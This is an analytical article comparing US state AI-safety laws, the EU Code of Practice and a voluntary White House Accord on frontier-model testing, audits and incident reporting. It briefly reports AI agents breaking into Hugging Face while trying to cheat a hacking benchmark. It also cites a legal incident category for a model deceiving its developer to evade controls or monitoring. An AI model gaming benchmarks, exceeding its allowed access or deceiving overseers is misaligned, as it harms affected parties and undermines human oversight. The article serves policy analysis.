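The state laws go further than the FLI Index on two subjects. They require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, which no indicator in the index covers. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy required it to notify authorities about a model that was too dangerous to release. Under these laws, a state agency could still learn about such a model if OpenAI assessed the risks of using it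 internally.

The states keep those summaries confidential, and a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it never makes available to outsiders. Anthropic probably wouldn't have to publish one for its unreleased Model 2, for example.

### Publishing a test and having to run one

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments under that framework. It doesn't specify which tests the developer must run.

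Suppose Heron's developer writes in its framework that it will check for biological risk with 20 multiple-choice questions. It gives Heron the quiz, publishes a summary and releases the model. The developer has probably complied, although one can learn almost nothing from the quiz about whether Heron could help a novice in a laboratory.

A competitor that promises an uplift trial with 150 volunteers, but runs out of time and releases its model without one, has broken its own framework. It could have to pay up to $1 million, even if its other tests were much better than the quiz.

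The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, while SaferAI gives higher scores for detailed and ambitious promises. A company's lawyers may well prefer a lower score to the legal risk of promising more. That risk is hard to judge because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it isn't yet clear what would count as violating a framework.

The European Code comes closer to requiring companies to test to a given standard. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Signatories also accept that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, so a 20-question quiz is unlikely to be enough. But each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown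 University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes that harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The 2026 amendment replaced the original article. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to publish their approach to risk and follow it, but doesn't include the ban.

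Supporters of California's approach can argue that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. If lawmakers had required a particular hacking benchmark in 2025, leading models might have scored near its maximum by 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts SB 53, which has no rigid testing regime, with the vetoed SB 1047. Under this approach, though, regulators may collect several years of summaries of poor tests.

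A duty to publish can still make scorecards more reliable. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies describe their tests truthfully, and all three state laws now prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The laws also make it riskier to publish nothing. xAI broke only its own promise when it released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, but a large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today would probably break California law.

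### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

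The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read them on its premises or by restricting notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing its secrets.

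These rules would settle some of the disputes over embedded evaluators, because a developer couldn't keep an unfavourable report entirely private. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it would be hard to decide whether a consulting firm has one if it audits Heron's developer and also earns fees from installing Heron for other businesses.

The audit is also narrower than the independent review in the FLI Index. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer chose good tests or drew the right conclusions from them. An auditor could give Heron's developer a clean report for running its 20-question quiz exactly as promised. That report would give the index's reviewers evidence that the company followed its own process, which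 is only part of what their indicator covers.

### What a company has to report

The state laws set short deadlines but define incidents narrowly. A developer has to report a critical safety incident, which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
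- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

If a spy copied Heron's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless somebody got hurt. By then, the most useful time to warn the state would have passed. The EU's rules look better here. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would probably include stolen weights, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

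The American definitions leave much room for argument about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported an injury, so only the definition about deception could apply. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI could reply that its agents were mainly trying to understand or cheat the benchmark, not to deceive the company, or that the incident didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

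If the laws had covered the Medicare breach, their deadlines would have required OpenAI to report it before 10 September 2026, when it emailed the Australian government. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, the EU's five-day limit on 17 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. However, the state laws generally require reports to go to a state agency, so even a prompt report wouldn't necessarily have reached Australia.

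The European Code also requires a company to send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports have to cover the cause and the corrections the company made. In the American states, developers only have to report the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They may add information later but don't have to.

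### The White House Accord

The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it.

The accord differs from the Illinois audit mainly in who gets the results. The accord's outside assessors report to a committee of the company's board, which could help directors who want to challenge management. Illinois requires the company to publish at least a redacted report.

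OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the accord in November, so the accord may already have affected the company's conduct. But Altman had also promised embedded evaluators in response to Amodei's pledge, which makes it hard to know how much the accord contributed. Its effect would be clearest if a company that had made no such promise let assessors in after signing.

### First reports and enforcement

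California could enforce its law throughout 2026, and the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began that August. New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force by December.

The Commission's capacity to use those powers was already a concern. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter endorsed a proposal to expand the EU's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also wanted faster hiring and higher pay, because regulators compete with AI companies for the same experts.

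The first official figures on incidents in the three states will arrive slowly:

| State | First report on incidents due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California | From 1 January 2027 | Anonymous totals for incidents the state has reviewed |
| New York | From 1 January 2028 | Anonymous totals and recommended changes to the law |
| Illinois | By 1 January 2029 | Anonymous totals and any recommended changes to the law |

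California's Department of Technology must also advise by January 2027 on whether the state should change its definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. A new computing threshold could extend the law to more companies or exclude some that it now covers.

Individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. If California received four reports in 2026, the public might learn that number but not whether one company filed all four. The totals could show whether companies use the system at all, but reviewers couldn't use them to grade Anthropic or OpenAI. In its next survey, the Future of Life Institute could ask each company how many reports it has filed and how long after discovering each incident it filed the report.
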